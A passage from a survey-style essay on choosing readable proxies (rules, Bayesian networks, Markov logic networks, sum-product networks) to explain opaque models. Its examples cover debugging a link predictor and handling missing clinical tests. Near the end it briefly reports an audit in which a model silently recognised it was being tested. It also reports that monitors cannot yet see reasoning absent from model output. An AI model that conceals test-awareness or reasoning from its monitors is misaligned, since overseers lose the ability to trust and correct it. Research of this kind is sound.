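The main objection to all these designs is that an opaque network still does the hardest part of the task. Chen and colleagues concede this about neural probabilistic circuits. For example, the network might respond to the background of a picture and output the result as an attribute of the object.

The 2025 robustness study found signs of a similar problem. Every diamond-shaped sign in its traffic-sign dataset was white. When Chen and Zhao made small changes to the pictures to make the network misidentify one attribute, its accuracy on other attributes also fell sharply. They suggest that the network had learned to use features of one attribute to recognise another, such as shape to recognise colour. If so, an explanation that a sign is "white" and "diamond-shaped" would seem to give two reasons when the network had relied on one.

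Attribute probabilities can also carry hidden information. Park describes how a network trained end to end may use the exact probability of an attribute to signal the class. It might give "red" a probability of 0.71 for one kind of sign and 0.73 for another, and the next layer could learn to tell the signs apart by that difference. One remedy is to make the last step depend only on definite attribute values, as neural probabilistic circuits do when they sum over combinations of attributes.

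The final stage of training for neural probabilistic circuits rewards only correct class predictions, not correct attributes. On the animal pictures, this stage raised the accuracy of the rule-based version from about 23% to 69%. That version's main explanation matched the animal's true attributes relatively rarely, even when the predicted class was correct. Chen and colleagues attribute the mismatch to rules that miss complex dependencies. Another possible cause is that the attribute outputs had drifted from what their names suggest.

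Checking for such drift means comparing the network's attribute outputs with labelled pictures after the final stage of training. Finding out how the network gets from pixels to "white" requires a separate explanation of the network, and Rudin's objection applies to that explanation too.

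## How should a representation be chosen for a given model and user?

When a readable model can't make the predictions itself, the best choice of proxy depends mostly on what its readers will do with it. Rules suit an engineer who is looking for mistakes. A Bayesian network or a sum-product network (SPN) suits someone who needs probabilities when some facts are unknown. A Markov logic network (MLN) is worth the extra effort only if those probabilities have to combine facts about several objects. None of the four can describe a large language model as a whole, because researchers haven't agreed on what terms such a description should use.

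### Six questions

The early questions can rule out whole families, and the later ones help to choose among the rest.

1. Are there named variables to describe the model in? All four families need them. A factorization of newspaper facts has relations and a clinical classifier has test results, but an image classifier has only pixels, so someone has to supply the names.
2. Do objects and relations matter? If a useful description has to mention a third entity, as the birthplace rule does, the main candidates are rules and MLNs. If each row of a table can stand alone, a Bayesian network or an SPN is enough.
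3. What form does the original model have? A few kinds of model have exact translations, which remove the need to fit a proxy, though often not the unnamed parts.
4. Which queries must the proxy answer? Rules are enough for working out what follows from known facts. Probabilities with arbitrary facts missing call for a tree or an SPN, and finding the most probable completion calls for a deterministic circuit, such as a cutset network.
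5. How much infidelity is tolerable, and where? Average fidelity matters less than fidelity on the cases the readers will meet.
6. Who will read the result, and for what purpose?

The last question needs at least a rough answer at the start, because the purpose determines which queries matter and which errors are tolerable.

The table compares the families. P marks an entry that follows from a proof or definition, E marks one that rests on an experiment, and J marks a judgement.

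| Criterion | Rules | Bayesian network | Markov logic network | Sum-product network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named parts | All (P) | All, unless it has hidden variables (P) | All (P) | The leaves, but usually not the sums (P) |
| Third entities | Yes (P) | Only as a template (P) | Yes (P) | Poor fit, even as a template (J) |
| Probabilities with facts missing | None (P) | Fast for a tree, hard in general (P) | Hard in general (P) | Fast (P) |
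| Exact match to a trained model | Single rules, for some graph neural networks (P) | Logistic regression, some graph neural networks (P) | Sigmoid networks, in an infinite limit (P) | Scores of several embeddings (P) |
| Fidelity to a factorization or embedding | Poor in 2015, later high on one benchmark with very many rules (E) | Better than the 2015 rules (E) | Not tested | Not tested |
| Finding mistakes | Exposed "move to ⇒ contained by" (E) | Had no direct link for it (E) | Probably similar to rules (J) | Poor unless it splits on named variables (J) |
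| Ease of reading | One rule is easy, thousands are not (J) | Graph easy, tables harder (J) | Formulas easy (J), weights can mislead (P) | Hard unless converted to a tree (J) |

Nearly all the entries on ease of reading are judgements, as were the positions of Bayesian networks and MLNs on DARPA's "notional" graph in Gunning's (2017) slides, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*.

### Debugging, explaining and auditing

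*Comprehensible Artificial Intelligence on Knowledge Graphs* (Schramm, Wehner and Schmid, 2024) lists four reasons for wanting a comprehensible model: to justify its output, find its risks and flaws, debug it, and uncover rules it has learned. A proxy that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

Debugging needs specific claims that someone can check against the original model. The proxy can be partial and even quite unfaithful, because a false lead only wastes time. If an engineer extracts 60 suspicious rules and only six describe real errors, she can still find all six in two hours by spending two minutes on each rule.

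Someone explaining a single decision has less room for error, since the person affected usually can't check the explanation. The natural question is what the model would have predicted without a particular fact, which takes an exact conditional probability to answer. Fidelity matters most near that case, so a small proxy for that region may do better than a large one for the whole model.

An auditor might want to establish that a model never approves a certain kind of loan. A proxy's high average fidelity doesn't establish this, because the forbidden approvals may be among the few cases on which the proxy and the model disagree. Testing the original model on random cases can't establish it either. If 3,000 random cases contain no violation, the auditor can be 95% confident only that fewer than about one case in 1,000 is a violation, and a small group of people could account for all of those.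 A guarantee requires either a proof about the original model, such as the proofs behind the sound rules for graph neural networks, or an output layer that prevents such approvals.

### How expertise changes which explanations help

Recent studies agree that no single explanation suits everyone, but they disagree about whether professional experience predicts who will benefit. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), healthcare workers said that detailed explanations could slow experts down, while brief ones gave trainees too little help in learning to reason through a case.

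A user's familiarity with the problem may matter more than their job title. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) grouped answers by whether participants already knew the solution, might work it out with more time, or couldn't solve the problem. People who knew the solution could check the AI's answer without an explanation. People who couldn't solve the problem did better with any of the explanations than with the answer alone. With one format, labelled E+/−, people performed about as well as with a summary of the AI's reasoning but accepted fewer wrong answers.

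Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, found that nothing they knew about clinicians beforehand, including their experience, predicted who would improve when shown explanations. Ten clinicians estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. Their average error was 23.5 days when they worked alone, 15.7 days when they saw a model's estimate, and 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation that compared parts of the image with earlier images. The last improvement was not statistically significant, and some clinicians did worse with explanations. Those who afterwards called the explanations helpful had tended to improve. With only ten clinicians, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of experience.

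The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a similar result for 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with an AI's prediction and to 88.5% when an explanation was added, but the further gain from the explanation was again not significant. In another study in the review, 118 non-experts understood counterfactual explanations better than explanations from LIME or another method, LRP. Counterfactual explanations show how an image would have to change to get a different answer.

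In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested people on judging tutors' praise, novices trusted the AI more than experts did. This made them more accurate overall, but they also relied on it too much when it was wrong. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that differences in users' knowledge explain many of the inconsistent results in explainable AI research. This is hard to check because most studies only ask people to rate their own knowledge.

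None of these experiments appears to have compared rules, Bayesian networks, MLNs and SPNs, so they are better evidence about how to present a proxy than about which one to build. A reasonable design would show a short rule first and give the probabilities on request. Whoever builds it should then test it with the intended readers and include cases where the original model is wrong.

### An engineer debugging a link predictor

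Suppose an engineer maintains a ComplEx embedding that fills gaps in a knowledge graph, and users have complained about strange predictions. She wants to find errors and can query the embedding as often as she likes. The graph's relations have names, and many useful descriptions involve three entities, so a plain tree or SPN is a poor fit. The embedding's scores can be written exactly as a circuit, but the circuit's leaves are tables of unnamed coordinates. Rules are the best choice here, including rules that name particular entities.

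One of Galárraga's rules for ComplEx was that authors are male. To check such a rule, the engineer could collect authors whose gender is missing from the graph and count how often the embedding scores "male" above "female". She would need the same count for other professions as a baseline. If the figures were 90% for authors and 75% for everyone else, the embedding would link authorship to gender beyond its general bias towards "male". She could then delete the profession from some of the authors' records, retrain the embedding and see whether the gap closed.

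An MLN is worth trying if many rules bear on the same fact and conflict. The engineer could take the 20 or so rules around one troublesome relation and learn their weights from the embedding's predictions. With so few formulas, exact inference may be feasible, so she could tell whether a mismatch with the embedding came from the MLN itself or from approximate inference.

The rules will not describe most of the embedding. Galárraga's miner found rules for only 58 of the 237 relations in ComplEx, so the engineer would have to sample and read predictions for the other 179. The engineer could also use a squared circuit to compute exactly how much of the circuit's probability falls on impossible triples, but that figure would apply only approximately to the embedding.

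### A doctor with missing test results

Khosravi, Liang and colleagues (2019) point out in *What to Expect of Classifiers?* that different doctors order different tests, so the people who train a classifier can't know in advance which results will be missing. A common remedy is to fill each gap with the average value. In *Handling missing values in clinical machine learning*, Stempfle, James and colleagues (2024) surveyed 55 people, mostly doctors, from French trauma centres and found little support for this remedy. The survey described a patient who might have haemorrhagic shock and had one measurement missing. Almost all of the 23 who answered said that learning the average haemoglobin level didn't affect their decision, and one explained that "each patient is unique".

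Another objection is that putting the average test result into a logistic regression doesn't generally give the average of the possible predictions. The same problem arose with hidden units, where passing on a unit's average value gave a different answer from averaging over its possible values.

Khosravi and colleagues compute the average prediction, weighting each possible value of the missing tests by its probability given the known results. Conditional Shapley values use the same average. The calculation is NP-hard even for a logistic regression combined with an arbitrary naive Bayes distribution. They avoid this difficulty by looking for a naive Bayes network whose predictions equal the logistic regression's on every complete input. The average is then an ordinary conditional probability, which takes linear time to compute.

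Many naive Bayes networks match any given logistic regression, and they can disagree when a feature's value is missing. One of the paper's examples has two yes-or-no features, which could be the results of two tests. The last row of the table follows from the published parameters.

| First test | Second test | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Positive | Negative | 0.74 | 0.74 |
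| Negative | Positive | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Negative | Negative | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Missing | Positive | 0.47 | 0.35 |

If the second test is positive, the probability that the first is also positive is 54% under network A and only 30% under network B. Both networks have perfect fidelity on complete inputs, so testing fidelity on those inputs can't distinguish them. Patient records can be used to choose between them. Khosravi and colleagues choose the network that gives the recorded features the highest probability. On five datasets of images, census records, forest types and DNA sequences, none of them clinical, their method handled missing features better than standard ways of filling them in.

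A naive Bayes network is both a Bayesian network and an SPN with a single sum. Other classifiers need other methods. For a decision tree, *Handling Missing Data in Decision Trees* (2020) gives an exact calculation that works with any distribution whose marginals are tractable. *On Tractable Computation of Expected Predictions* (2019) pairs a circuit for the features with a compatible circuit for the predictions, and its method takes time that grows with the square of their size. There is generally no exact method for a neural network, but one could draw plausible values for the missing tests from an SPN and average the network's predictions. That SPN would describe the patients, so it wouldn't be a proxy for the network.

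All of these calculations go wrong if the fact that a value is missing is informative. When doctors skip a test for patients who look well, a missing result suggests a lower risk, and an average over the possible results does not account for this. One remedy is to add "test ordered" as a variable.

A screen could show the doctor, instead of the network, that the estimated risk is 0.47, and that it would be 0.70 if the missing test came back positive and 0.20 if negative. This would help the doctor decide whether to order the test. One clinician in the survey by Stempfle and colleagues wanted any filled-in value "clearly indicated, ideally with the associated uncertainty". More explanation than this could do harm. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice.

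### A language model with no agreed vocabulary

A large language model fails the first of the six questions. Its inputs and outputs are words, which combine in too many ways for a readable proxy to cover, and researchers disagree about what to call the model's internal quantities. A hidden Markov model can imitate some of the output, but its thousands of states have no names either.

Neurons are one possible vocabulary. Many researchers gave up on them because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, and instead trained a second model to split the activity into cleaner features. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues for studying the original network's neurons directly. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) report in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and predictable and can be described concisely.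 In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

But a proxy would need more than names for neurons. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so representing even one fact might take a large network of variables. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) explain in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that two components can also have a strong connection even though they are never active together. Translating every weight into an MLN formula would turn these connections into formulas that look important but describe nothing the model does.

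Ordinary language is the other main candidate. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One learns to turn a vector of internal activity into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the vector from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model had detected that it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but doesn't directly reward faithful or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Unlike an MLN or an SPN, these descriptions don't define probabilities or provide rules for drawing conclusions.

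*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks. That has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text has gone better. The company's monitors already use such translation tools, but the team doesn't consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team changed direction partly out of urgency, because newer models can do more reasoning that never appears in their written output. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Engels and colleagues described a similar shift in their team at Google DeepMind, from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems.

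A small proxy can still describe a language model's behaviour on a narrow task. Suppose a company uses a language model to sort loan applications. An analyst could write applications that vary in income, debt, age and postcode, record the model's decisions, and fit a decision tree or a small Bayesian network to them. The result would apply only to applications written in the same style as the analyst's, so the analyst would need to test the proxy's fidelity again if the wording changed.

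None of the four families is a good choice in two other situations. The first is when a readable model predicts as accurately as the opaque one, because the readable model should then normally replace the opaque one. The second is when a user wants a short description that is also highly faithful across all 4,111 relations of the 2015 factorization, because such a description probably doesn't exist.

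### Should corrections to a proxy change the original model?

Sánchez and colleagues also asked whether a proxy should give users a way to change the original model. If a user deletes "move to ⇒ contained by" from a list of extracted rules, the factorization still makes the same mistake, and the list becomes a less faithful description of it.

Rocktäschel, one of the 2015 paper's authors, developed a way to pass rules back. In *Combining Representation Learning with Logic for Language Processing* (2017), he extracted rules from a matrix factorization, had people mark the correct ones, and trained a factorization on those rules together with the facts. Each rule becomes a penalty. If the model gives the "if" part a probability *p* and the "then" part a probability *q*, and we treat the two as independent, the penalty is

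$$-\ln\big(1 - p(1-q)\big)$$

For the earlier pair with scores of 0.9 for "professor at" and 0.6 for "employee at", the penalty is −ln 0.64, or about 0.45. Training can reduce this penalty by raising the score for "employee at", as intended, or by lowering the score for "professor at". The factorization trained with rules was more accurate than earlier factorizations and could predict relations with few or no training facts.

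This method applies each rule to particular pairs of entities, which becomes slow with many rules. Rocktäschel therefore gives a faster one that adjusts only the relation vectors. If no pair vector contains a negative number, and every coordinate of "employee at" is at least as large as the same coordinate of "professor at", then every pair scores at least as high for "employee at" as for "professor at". The rule then holds for all pairs, including ones the model has never seen. But it also holds for the visiting professors who were exceptions in the original table, so enforcing a rule that is only usually right can introduce new errors.

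To remove a false rule rather than add a true one, the engineer would need a penalty for predicting "move to" and "contained by" together, such as −ln(1 − *pq*), where *p* and *q* are their scores. With scores of 0.95 and 0.8, this penalty is about 1.43, and it shrinks as the score for "contained by" falls. The faster method handles only implications, so it can't express this prohibition. A more general correction, that only places can be contained by other places, would also prevent similar mistakes that nobody has noticed yet.

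Gunning listed "How do I correct an error?" among the questions users ask about AI, although in his slides he treated correctability as "extra credit" when measuring explanations. The DARPA team behind the video system aimed to let users correct its probabilistic model. Such a correction affects the system's answers directly, because the model helps produce them. A separate proxy might make mistakes that the original model doesn't, so before correcting the proxy, the engineer should confirm that the original makes the same mistake.

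An engineer should change the original model only after that check, and only when the person proposing the correction has good grounds for the general rule. A doctor who disagrees with one prediction may know something about that patient that was not in the classifier's input, which does not justify retraining it for all patients. After any retraining, the engineer needs to test whether the mistake is gone and whether other predictions have changed, and then extract a new proxy, since the old one describes the previous model.
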